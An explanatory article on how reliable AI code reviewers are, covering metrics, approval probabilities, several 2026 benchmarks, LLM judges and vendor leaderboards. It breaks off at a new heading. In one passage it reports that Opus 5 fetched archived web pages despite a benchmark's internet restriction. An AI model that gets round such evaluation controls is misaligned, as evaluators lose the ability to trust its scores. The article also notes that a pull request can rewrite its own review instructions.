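# AI systems as code reviewers: how reliable they are and how their reviews can be audited

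## What code review does, and what trusting a reviewer means

In code review, someone other than the author of a change to a program examines the proposed change, usually before it is merged into the shared code. For most of the practice's history, the reviewer was a colleague. Since about 2025, the reviewer has often been an AI system, and quite often another AI system wrote the change.

On most platforms, reviewers examine a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes with a title and a description. GitHub's *About pull requests*, a help page from the largest code-hosting site, describes the usual process. A developer makes a separate copy of the code (a branch), changes it there, and opens a pull request asking to merge the result into the main version. The pull request also contains the discussion, the results of automatic checks such as tests, and the diff. A diff, as GitHub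 uses the word, is the difference between the two branches, meaning the lines that the pull request adds, removes or alters. Reviewers read the diff, comment on particular lines, and then approve the pull request, ask for changes or only comment. Many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge.

Reviewers look first for defects, which are faults that make the code behave wrongly. A typical defect is a loop that retries forever when a server rejects requests without specifying a wait time. The loop does no harm until the server is busy. Reviewers also look for security faults, such as a database query that lets one customer read another's records. They also look for code that works but is hard to maintain, such as a function that duplicates an existing one, so that the next person has to make every fix twice. Review also has purposes that bug counts don't measure. *Level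 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code alongside defect detection.

### From inspections to pull requests

Early code review mostly consisted of programmers asking a colleague for help when they got stuck. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, date the first rigorous method to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described the formal inspection. A trained moderator led a small team through an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and a follow-up. The team used written checklists and recorded the defects it found, and nothing passed until someone had verified the rework. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%, though he was assessing his own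 method and later results varied with the setting.

Inspection meetings took a lot of time, and in the 1990s researchers began to doubt that they were worthwhile. Lawrence Votta found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing alone. Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono compared inspections with and without meetings and found no significant difference in the defects detected. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache lived all over the world and could not hold meetings, so they posted changes to mailing lists and argued about them by email. Google built Mondrian, a web tool for review, in 2006, and GitHub's launch in 2008 made the pull request the common form of review. Automatic tests and bug-pattern checkers then took over some of the routine work.

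Code review today is faster and far more widespread than Fagan's inspections, but it leaves less of a record. Fagan's inspections produced a checklist and a defect log, while a reviewer today can approve a change with a single click and no comment, so nothing shows what they examined.

### How a review agent works

A review agent is a language model that reviews a pull request and can search the repository (all of the project's code) and run commands. Two commercial products, GitHub's Copilot code review and Anthropic's Code Review, illustrate the usual steps.

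A review starts when someone opens a pull request, pushes new commits to it, or asks for a review. The agent receives the diff and the description, and may also read linked issues, the tickets that state what the change is supposed to achieve. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026), reading these issues helps the agent flag code that looks reasonable in isolation but does not meet the project's requirements. Most agents also take instructions from files in the repository. Copilot reads those files from the branch under review, according to GitHub's user guide, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review.

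The agent next searches the rest of the code, because a diff shows so little of it. Suppose a change makes a function return nothing where it used to return zero. The changed line may be correct, and the crash will happen in another file that calls the function but isn't in the diff. An agent that reads only the diff can find this bug only by luck. Copilot works in a temporary development environment where a team can install the project's tools and dependencies. An agent with this kind of set-up can run code as well as read it.

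The agent then has to decide which suspected problems to report. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a pipeline in which several agents work in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. A verification step checks each candidate against the code's actual behaviour to remove false positives. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity, and posts each finding (one reported problem) as a comment on the relevant line, along with a summary. The average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. GitHub says Copilot usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds, so the two products may be doing rather different amounts of work.

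A review can miss a real defect at any of these stages. The agent may never open the relevant file, may open it and not see the problem, or may suspect the problem but discard it at verification. The team's settings may also suppress it. For example, Anthropic's sample instructions cap minor findings at five per review and exclude generated files. The code's author can't tell these cases apart, because no comment appears in any of them.

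### Scoring a reviewer

Take 100 invented changes, of which 10 contain a serious bug and 90 are clean. A reviewer either flags a change or approves it. Assume, to keep the counting simple, that each flag carries one finding, and that when the change is bad the finding names the actual bug. (In real reviews a comment can land on a bad change and complain about something else entirely.)

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
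|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Clean | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Recall is the share of known defects that the reviewer reports, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of its findings that are real problems, here 7 of 25, or 28%. A false approval is the approval of a change that contains a serious defect, and this reviewer gave three. A false alarm is a report of a defect in correct code, and the reviewer raised 18.

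Recall and precision trade off against each other. If 10 of 100 changes each contain a bug, a reviewer who flags all 100 has perfect recall but only 10% precision, and the review is useless. If the reviewer flags only one change, correctly, precision is perfect but nine bugs get through. So either number means little when a vendor quotes it without the other.

The three false approvals are 30% of the bad changes and 4% of the approvals. The 30% is how often the reviewer approved a bad change. Someone about to merge an approved change needs the 4%, because it estimates the chance that the change is bad.

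### What an approval is worth

For merging code, trusting a reviewer means believing that a change the reviewer approved is much less likely to contain a serious bug than a change picked at random. This belief can be true or false, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less likely a serious bug is after approval.

Let b be the share of all changes that contain a serious bug, r the reviewer's recall, and s the share of clean changes that it approves. The share of changes that are both bad and approved is b(1 − r). The share that are both clean and approved is (1 − b)s. So the chance that an approved change is bad is:

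P(bug | approved) = b(1 − r) / [ b(1 − r) + (1 − b)s ]

With the numbers in the table, this is (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. The chance was 10% before the review, so the approval has reduced the risk by more than half.

If the reviewer instead flags only 30% of the bad changes and everything else stays the same, it approves seven bad changes along with the same 72 clean ones, so about 9% of approved changes (7 of 79) are bad. The team has paid for a review, waited for it and dealt with 18 false alarms, but an approval lowers its estimate of the chance that a change is bad only from 10% to 9%.

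| Bad changes flagged | Bad changes approved | All changes approved | Chance that an approved change is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 80 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 7 | 79 | 8.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 77 | 6.5% |
| 70% | 3 | 75 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 1 | 73 | 1.4% |

Approval from the reviewer in the top row carries no information, because that reviewer flags a fifth of the bad changes and a fifth of the clean ones, as it would if it flagged changes at random. Approval multiplies the odds of a bug by (1 − r)/s, the rate at which the reviewer approves bad changes divided by the rate at which it approves clean ones. For the reviewer with 70% recall, this ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. For the one with 30% recall, it is 0.875, so approval changes the odds only a little.

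These recall figures are invented, and those of real systems have to be measured. But the formula shows what else one would need to know, including the quality of the incoming code. If 20% of changes are bad instead of 10%, an approval from the 70% reviewer leaves a risk of nearly 9%, about the same as the much weaker reviewer left when 10% were bad. If a team's developers become careless, for example because an AI system writes the code and nobody reads it before submission, the team can lose the whole benefit of a good reviewer even if the reviewer gets no worse.

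False alarms also affect how far an approval can be trusted, though less obviously. Suppose the 70% reviewer starts approving only 40% of clean changes. It still misses three bad changes, but it now approves 36 clean ones instead of 72, so the chance that an approved change is bad rises to 7.7%. Being stricter lowers that chance only if it reduces approvals of bad changes by a larger proportion than approvals of clean ones.

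How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each has 70% recall, and a change approved by one of them has a 4% chance of a serious bug. If they make their mistakes independently, a second approval lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, it stays at 4%.

An average catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of bug a reviewer misses. A reviewer might catch nearly every missing null check but almost no timing errors between two processes. The overall rate understates how reliable the reviewer is on a change that touches only documentation, and may dangerously overstate it on one that touches payments. Trust in a reviewer should therefore be specific to a type of change and a type of defect.

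### Helping and deciding

A team can trust a reviewer to help or to decide. When the reviewer only helps, a person still reads the change and uses the findings as extra material. When it decides, its approval is enough to merge the change.

Helping a human reviewer is an easier standard to meet than replacing one. If the human still reads just as carefully, the three false approvals in the table do no harm, because nobody relied on them. The seven real findings are useful, but the 18 false alarms take time to check, so precision largely determines whether the tool is worth having. If the AI reviewer makes the decision, the three false approvals become three serious bugs in the product, and recall on serious defects matters most. A reviewer with 30% recall and few false alarms could be a very good helper, but relying on it alone would be close to having no review.

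The products differ in whether they can approve a pull request. Anthropic's tool neither approves nor blocks, and its check on the pull request always ends in a neutral state. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says approval is "still a human call." GitHub had a similar rule until 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators may let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires, as a teammate's would. The option is in public preview and off by default, new commits cancel the approval, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. Given the argument above, the path restriction is sensible because a team can let Copilot's approval count for documentation but not for payment code.

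In practice, the line is easier to cross than these settings suggest. GitHub says Copilot leaves no comment in 29% of its reviews, and presents this as a strength because it considers silence better than noise. But a busy colleague who sees that the bot had nothing to add may well skim the diff and approve. The human has then formally made the decision, but based it on the bot's silence, so the formula for the value of an approval applies equally to that silence.

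### How much reviewing AI systems now do

Developers have adopted AI code review quickly. GitHub said in March 2026 that Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on its platform. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of these, 93% had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

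The closest study of how AI coding affects human review is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. Among pull requests not opened by bots, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The final shares add up to 152%, so at least half of these pull requests had both kinds of review by the end.

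The share of pull requests that received a human review with a written comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval, which moved AI from helping reviewers to deciding. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending for coding tools, so it may be ahead of the industry rather than typical of it.

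Not all public projects show the same drift. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged, agent-written pull requests on GitHub with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% in early 2026. They warn that the comparison between agent and human pull requests can reverse under a different defensible definition, such as one that counts the developer who set the agent to work as an independent reviewer. At the other extreme, StrongDM's instructions to its agents, quoted by Newman and colleagues, forbid human review of code.

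## How many real bugs AI reviewers find

How far a team can rely on an AI reviewer depends first on its recall, the share of known problems it reports. In tests from 2026, recall ranged from 8% to about 80%. Some of this spread reflects progress between models, and the rest comes from what each test counted as a problem and how much of the code the reviewer could see.

### What the tests count as a bug

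Any test of recall needs a ground truth, a list of the problems it treats as present in the code. Nobody knows every bug in a real pull request, so researchers must build this list from some other record.

The easiest record to test AI reviewers against is the comments that human reviewers left. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 merged pull requests with their human comments and tested eight models on 100 of them. No model found more than 31% of the issues the humans had raised. But human comments make a poor list of bugs, because they include matters of taste and design and leave out whatever the reviewers missed. A model that reports a serious bug nobody mentioned gets no credit for it. The 31% therefore measures how often a model raised the same points as people, which is only loosely related to how many bugs it found.

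*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which turns human review comments into executable tests. For each comment, a language model wrote a test that fails on the original code and passes once a developer has addressed the comment. A coding agent then revises the original code using only the AI reviewer's findings, and the reviewer gets credit if the test passes. The best of the four tools tested, Claude Code, passed 32.1% of the 234 tests. The paper's headline figure of about 40% is the share of tests that at least one of the four tools passed.

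With this method, nobody has to decide whether two comments mean the same thing, but often only one particular repair passes. About 82% of the tests check the text of the code instead of running it. In one case, a human reviewer asked the author to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code pointed out the same limit but suggested raising it. It failed because the test checks for the name of the unlimited field type. The human reviewers' score of 100% was guaranteed, because Zhang and colleagues discarded every test that the coding agent couldn't pass when given the human comment.

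A third approach starts from a bug that someone reported and fixed. Researchers find the pull request that last changed the faulty lines, then ask the AI to review that pull request as it stood at the time. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) has 174 such tasks, built from a well-known collection of fixed bugs in Python projects. The best systems, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33% of the bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs on a larger scale for a benchmark called CRBugBench, where the best model found 71.9%.

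Traced bugs are the best of these ground truths for measuring bug detection, because each one is a fault that somebody confirmed and fixed. But tracing can identify the wrong pull request, since the last person to change a line may only have reformatted it. Yang and colleagues had a language model check 1,168 traced pairs of bug and pull request, and it rejected 432 (37%). The procedure for CR-Bench-v2 has no comparable check, so some of its pull requests may not contain the bug the reviewer is supposed to find, which would lower every score.

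| Benchmark | Ground truth | What the reviewer could use | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRBench | Human comments | One short prompt | 31% (DeepSeek V3) |
| c-CRAB | Tests written from human comments | A complete review tool | 32% (Claude Code) |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Traced bugs | The diff and description, no tools | 34% (GPT-5-mini) |
| CRBugBench | Traced bugs, plus bugs that human reviewers caught | The whole repository, with tools | 72% (Claude Opus 5) |

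### Why the results differ so much

The models in SWE-PRBench worked under the tightest limits. Each saw a single prompt of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens and could not open any other file. Several, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were already old when the paper appeared in March 2026. Kumar found that adding more context to the prompt lowered the models' overall scores, and advises teams to show a model only the diff. This advice probably doesn't apply to review agents, which choose what to open.

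The reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 had no tools either, with the possible exception of Gemini Code Assist, whose workings Google does not disclose. They read the diff and, in the stronger set-up, criticised and revised their first attempt. Even so, most of the gap between 33% and 72% seems to come from the models rather than the lack of tools. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 without tools, and 33.4% of the comparable bugs in CRBugBench, those discovered after merge, with the whole repository available. So close a match is partly luck, because the bugs, prompts and judges all differ, but it suggests that the two benchmarks are about equally hard. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the same after-merge bugs. The remaining few points of the gap arise because CRBugBench's headline figure also averages in bugs that people caught before merge, which are easier.

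Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, similarly found 31% of the issues in SWE-PRBench and 33% of the bugs in CRBugBench, averaged over both kinds of bug. A detection rate of about a third therefore describes small or older models fairly well, but not the best reviewers available by the second half of 2026.

### How CRBugBench works

CRBugBench has 1,000 public tasks from 98 GitHub repositories in five programming languages, and 800 more from two very large private repositories at one company. Half of the public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before merge and the author then fixed. The other half contain a bug that people discovered only after merge.

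To find the first kind, Yang and colleagues started with 1.4 million comment threads on merged pull requests. They removed comments by bots, by the pull request's author and others that were unsuitable, then sampled 8,639 of the rest. They used a language model to discard comments that didn't report a bug, such as remarks about style or naming, which left 865. For the second kind, they took fixes that closed a properly described bug report and traced the repaired lines to an earlier pull request using git blame, a tool that shows which commit last changed each line. They kept at most 12 of the clearest cases per repository, and 689 passed the later checks. After dropping tasks that would not build, they sampled 500 of each kind.

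The researchers examined 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 valid, so even a perfect reviewer might score only about 92%. The way the bugs were selected could also make the benchmark easier than real code review. A fix that only adds lines, such as a missing permission check, leaves no old line to trace, so bugs caused by missing code may be under-represented. Bugs with several origins probably are too.

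For each task, the agent gets the repository as it was at the time, the diff, and the pull request's title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It runs in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, with reasoning effort set high where the model allows it, and writes a list of findings ranked by severity. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) decide by majority vote whether any finding describes the known bug. The score is recall@k, the share of known bugs that appear among the reviewer's k highest-ranked findings.

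The researchers deleted the later history from each repository and restricted internet access to keep agents from looking up the fix. The restriction was evidently incomplete, because Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages on one task. An AI-assisted audit of the agents' actions found no cheating, which is reassuring, but less so than an effective block would have been.

| Model | Before merge: recall@1 | Before merge: recall@5 | After merge: recall@1 | After merge: recall@5 | Findings per review |
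|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 79.6% | 36.2% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 59.1% | 27.0% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 65.6% | 29.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 63.9% | 30.0% | 47.8% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.4% | 54.7% | 21.4% | 33.4% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 43.0% | 17.6% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

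Every model did worse on bugs discovered after merge, as one would expect, since a person had already spotted each before-merge bug by reading the change. The after-merge figure is more interesting for a team that already has human reviewers, because those bugs got past whatever review took place. Opus 5 put 64.2% of them in its top five findings, at an average cost of $3.38 per review.

Detection rates depend on a model's settings as well as on the model itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model, improved its detection rate from about 36% to 57% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, at 23 times the cost. A detection rate reported without the effort setting is therefore a poor guide to what a team will get from the same model on a tighter budget.

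### Has detection really improved by half?

In the paper's results, recall@5 averaged over both kinds of bug rose from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% for Opus 5, released in July. Average recall@1 rose less, from 36.2% to about 42%, so the newer model is only a modest improvement for a developer who reads just the first finding.

Much of the difference between these two measures comes from the length of the reviews. Opus 4.6 lists 2.3 findings on average and Opus 5 lists 6.3, so a limit of five hardly affects Opus 4.6, while Opus 5 tends to use all five places. Under Recall@5, Opus 5 therefore gets about twice as many chances to name the bug.

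Yang and colleagues also ran some models with a prompt that asks for more comprehensive findings, which helps estimate how much longer lists improve recall. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 went from 2.8 findings per review to 4.7, and its recall@5 rose from 58% to 64%. Opus 5 scored eight points higher than that with the ordinary prompt. With the comprehensive prompt, it listed about ten findings per review, but its recall@5 did not improve. The improvement thus comes partly from listing more findings and partly from greater ability. Opus 4.6 did not get the comprehensive prompt, so the exact split of its 24-point gap is unknown.

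It is also unknown how many findings in the longer lists are useful, because CRBugBench doesn't measure precision. Each task has one known bug, and the benchmark counts a finding about anything else as neither right nor wrong. Opus 4.6 produced about five findings for every known bug it caught, and Opus 5 produced about eight. The findings that didn't match a known bug could be real bugs that nobody recorded, trivial remarks or false alarms.

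Unrecorded bugs may be common. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search entire repositories for bugs, compared the findings of ten leading models with 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed. The models tended to agree with each other but not with the maintainers. Some of the findings they agree on could be real bugs that maintainers haven't fixed yet, and some could be shared mistakes, so a finding's absence from the list of fixed bugs is weak evidence that it is wrong.

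CRBugBench also can't measure how reliable an approval from these models would be. It has no set of clean changes and doesn't require the agent to give a verdict, so the share of clean changes each model would approve is unknown.

### What makes a bug harder to find

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a change and a bug affects detection, holding the others constant, and they reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 70% chance of detection gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves those odds to about 1.17, which is a 54% chance of detection. The last column below applies each ratio to a bug that the reviewer would otherwise catch 70% of the time.

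| Feature | Odds ratio | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger diff (by one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.591 | 58% |
| Diff that mixes more kinds of change | 0.795 | 65% |
| Pull request that fixes a bug, compared with one that adds a feature | 0.521 | 55% |
| Usability bug, compared with a functional one | 0.454 | 51% |
| High-severity bug, compared with a lesser one | 1.906 | 82% |
| Bug visible in the diff, compared with one that isn't | 2.621 | 86% |

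Visibility has the largest effect. The earlier example of a crash in a file outside the diff is one of the harder bugs to find. Large and mixed diffs presumably make bugs harder to find because there is more to check and the parts can interact in more ways. The result for bug-fixing pull requests is less obvious. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent focuses on whether the fix works and less on what else it might break. The regression shows only an association, so it can't confirm this explanation.

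AI reviewers are more likely to catch severe bugs. Pereira and colleagues found that the GPT-5 models caught 46% to 49% of high-severity defects but only 26% to 27% of medium ones. In CRBugBench, programming language and repository size made no significant difference after the regression controlled for diff size.

Detection rates were up to 25.5% lower (apparently percentage points) on the private repositories than on the public ones. About a fifth of the gap arose because only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. The private repositories also contain over 100,000 source files on average, against about 3,000 for the public ones, and reviewing them often takes knowledge of the company's own systems.

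Memory could be another reason, since public projects and their bug fixes are probably in the models' training data and the private code is not. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tested reviewers on faulty patches to the web framework Django, found no sign that memory helped. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted wrong patches more often when it could fully recall the correct fix. That was one model on one project, so the question is still open. Until it is settled, a company with a large private codebase should assume that results from GitHub overstate how well AI reviewers will do on its code.

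### How reliable LLM judges are

All of these benchmarks except c-CRAB depend on an LLM judge, a language model used to decide whether a finding matches the ground truth. The judge can be wrong, and a biased judge could change a benchmark's result even if the reviewers stayed the same.

CR-Bench-v2 provides the clearest evidence on this because three judge models scored the same comments. For GPT-5-mini's single-pass reviews, the judges produced similar detection rates of 21.3%, 23.0% and 25.9%. The usefulness rate, the share of comments worth acting on, varied far more, from 36.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 95.5% with GPT-5.4. Scoring detection is fairly well defined because the judge can compare comments with a specific bug description, but scoring usefulness depends much more on the judge's standards, which seem to differ greatly among the three models.

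Even expert developers often disagree about how to classify review comments. Three of them each sorted 60 comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7%, so it was about as good as another human at this task.

Researchers often report agreement as kappa, a number that is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. In CRBugBench, kappa between the judges and the researchers was 0.89 on 40 reviews. In SWE-PRBench, where the judge also has to separate plausible comments from fabricated ones, it was 0.75 on 30 comments, and kappa between that judge and a second one was only 0.62. These human checks are all small, but they are consistent with the CR-Bench-v2 result and suggest that LLM judges' recall figures are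 more trustworthy than their precision or usefulness figures.

### Seeded bugs and real pull requests

Testers can get a ground truth with less effort by deliberately adding known bugs, called seeded defects, to code changes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared 100 such changes with 50 real pull requests. (Shivam Kumar, the first author, is not the Kumar of SWE-PRBench.) The paper reports, surprisingly, that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that every model's performance nearly collapsed on the real pull requests.

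They measure performance with F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. The hypothetical reviewer from the previous section, with 28% precision and 70% recall, has an F1 of 0.40. Haiku's F1 was 0.847 on the seeded bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests, which is 92% lower.

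Some fall is plausible, because the seeded changes had a median length of five lines and contained familiar mistakes such as a missing null check, while the real ones had a median of 117 lines. But the figure of 92% is hard to believe, because the ground truth for the real pull requests looks faulty. The researchers took merged bug fixes and automatically marked the lines that each fix had removed or changed as the locations of bugs. They don't say that they reversed the fixes before showing them to the models. If they didn't reverse them, the models were reviewing code in which the bug had already been fixed, and a reviewer that correctly found nothing wrong would have scored zero.

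The same paper contains a better estimate. On an independent set of 50 real pull requests with human-checked comments, from the company Martian, Haiku reached an F1 of 0.364, which would be 57% below its score on the seeded bugs. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests reviewers over several rounds of revision, also has Haiku 4.5 scoring around 0.2 to 0.3. Seeded bugs therefore seem to inflate AI reviewers' scores by a factor of two or three, not the factor of 13 that the headline implies.

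The smaller model's win is somewhat better supported, because it also appeared on Martian's pull requests, where Haiku's recall was 41% and Sonnet's 22%. The likely reason is again the length of the reviews. On the study's real pull requests, Haiku reported 2.0 findings per change and Sonnet 1.1, and Sonnet had slightly higher precision throughout. The result doesn't show that smaller models are better in general. In CRBugBench, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 beat Haiku 4.5 by more than 20 points on both kinds of bug, though Haiku ran there without extended reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Luna nearly matched the larger Sol at about a third of the cost.

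There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. One of its three authors works at VibeOps, which makes an automated code review product. All the models used that product's review prompt, and the acknowledgements describe the work as part of the VibeOps project. The paper also reports that recall fell from 29% to 23% or less when Haiku's findings were pooled with another model's. Adding findings can't remove a bug already caught, so the calculation is probably wrong.

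### Why vendor leaderboards need care

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish many of the best-known comparisons, and their own products tend to win. Qodo inserted 580 issues into 100 real pull requests, and its tool came first with an F1 of 60.1%. Tenki tested seven tools on 122 bugs in 50 pull requests, and its tool came first with 69% recall. Qodo's survey of the field, *AI Code Review Benchmarks*, admits that the publisher's product often wins and counts Qodo's test among the vendor-run ones.

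This can happen without cheating, through ordinary choices about how to run a test. Elsayed's *How we benchmark AI code reviewers* describes one example, Tenki's test, in unusual detail. The 50 pull requests come from a benchmark that a rival, Greptile, published in July 2025. Tenki collected its own reviews and Devin's in April 2026, but for the other five tools it re-scored comments they had made in July 2025. So it compared its current product with versions of those five that were nine months old. Since detection rates can change this much in half a year, the age gap alone could decide the ranking.

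Greptile's original test had one bug per pull request. Tenki also added other bugs it identified in the same diffs to the ground truth, and chose to score each bug separately. It caught 84 bugs, and the next best tools, Greptile and Devin, caught 44 each. Counting the pull requests in which a tool found at least one bug instead gives Tenki 32, Greptile 31, and Devin and Cursor 30 each. Scoring per bug is arguably better, since it doesn't give full marks for finding one bug out of nine. But Tenki's large lead almost disappears under the other method, which is also reasonable, so the lead is not a solid basis for choosing a product.

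How Tenki compares with other tools also depends on the metric. Tenki's precision was 0.30, because 197 of its 289 comments matched no known bug. Its F1 of 0.42 was practically the same as Devin's 0.41, although Devin found about half as many bugs with far fewer comments. Elsayed reports all of this plainly. Tenki publishes the individual verdicts so that others can check them, but not the judges' prompts or the full bug descriptions.

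Different judges can also produce different scores from the same reviews. Qodo cites a catch rate of 82% from Greptile's benchmark, apparently Greptile's own score. When Tenki's judges re-scored Greptile's comments from that run, they judged that Greptile had correctly identified a bug in only 62% of the pull requests, even though their list of bugs was longer.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of leaderboards suggests. Greptile, Augment, Martian and Tenki all use versions of the same 50 pull requests, so their results are not four independent tests. Qodo uses a separate set, but its 580 inserted issues include breaches of each project's coding rules as well as bugs. This probably suits Qodo's own product, which is designed to enforce such rules.

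Even a vendor's tests of other companies' models are hard to compare with academic tests. CodeRabbit, another maker of review tools, says GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of the known issues in its evaluation. The same model averaged 57% in CRBugBench. CodeRabbit warns against reading its reports as a leaderboard because the prompts, judges and product versions changed between them.

### Models released since August 2026

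The models in CRBugBench date from July 2026 or earlier. Two later papers test newer ones, and both look at narrower tasks.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI agents on 265 code changes that had introduced a security flaw. Grok 4.6, released in August, found 78.1% of the flaws. GLM 5.3 found 74.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found 74.0%. Different agents missed different flaws, and 91.3% of the flaws were found by at least one agent. As in CRBugBench, the correct finding often wasn't listed first. Opus 5.5's first finding named the flaw in only about half of its reviews.

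The 74.0% for Opus 5.5 and the 71.9% for Opus 5 are not directly comparable, because one test covers only security flaws and the other covers bugs in general. Claude Sonnet 5, which was run on both tests, found 59% of the security flaws and 55% of the bugs in CRBugBench. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the two tests are similarly hard and that the autumn models are not much better than those of July.

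The security test also included a repaired version of each change. The agents never reported the original flaw in the repaired code, but their total number of findings fell by only 4% for Grok 4.6 and 13% for Opus 5.5. A developer could hardly have told the flawed version from the repaired one by counting findings.

The second paper, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models accept or reject Django patches, 55 of which looked plausible but were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 37 of the 55 at low effort, 26 at medium and 25 at high, so most of the benefit came from moving from low to medium. For the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, medium effort cost much less than high, but the study couldn't show that it was as accurate.

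Even at high effort, one of the strongest models available approved 45% of the wrong patches. These patches were designed to be deceptive, and the model would probably approve a smaller share of ordinary faulty changes. But if a reviewer's approval is enough to merge a change, the reviewer has to catch wrong changes that look right.

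## Reviews that look competent and miss the defect

A review comment can be worth acting on but unrelated to the defect that matters, so a reviewer that writes accurate, sensible comments may still find very few bugs. The developer sees the comments but not the bugs the reviewer missed, and may well assume from the quality of the comments that the reviewer understood the change and would have caught a serious bug.

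### Useful comments and missed bugs

Pereira and colleagues scored usefulness and detection on the same reviews. The usefulness rate is:

U = (H + S) / R

H is the number of comments that identify the known bug, S the number of valid suggestions about something else, such as style or speed, and R the total number of comments. The detection rate, which Pereira and colleagues call the known-defect detection rate (KDDR), is:

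KDDR = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_B) / B

B is the number of pull requests, each with one known bug. For pull request i, dᵢ is 1 if at least one comment identifies its bug and 0 otherwise. U is a share of comments while KDDR is a share of bugs, so U can be high even when H is zero.

Suppose a pull request changes how an online shop pays refunds, and a customer who clicks twice now gets refunded twice. A reviewer leaves five sound comments, about a misleading variable name, a duplicated helper function, a missing log message, an outdated code comment and a slow database query. Then H = 0, S = 5 and R = 5, so U is 100%, while d for this pull request is 0. After the author makes all five changes, the shop still pays the refund twice. Another reviewer catches the double refund but also makes four mistaken complaints, so its usefulness rate is only 20%.

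Three judges rated 78.0% of Google's Gemini Code Assist's comments useful on average, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs, or about 14 of 174. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 both found about a third of the bugs, although GPT-5-mini's usefulness rate was 17 percentage points lower.

Some of Gemini's valid suggestions may have been real bugs that nobody had recorded, so its reviews were not necessarily as trivial as the invented one. The two measures are also related, since having a model criticise and revise its own review raised both for every model tested. But a team that knew only the 78.0% figure could not have guessed the 8.1% figure from it.

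### Comments that developers act on

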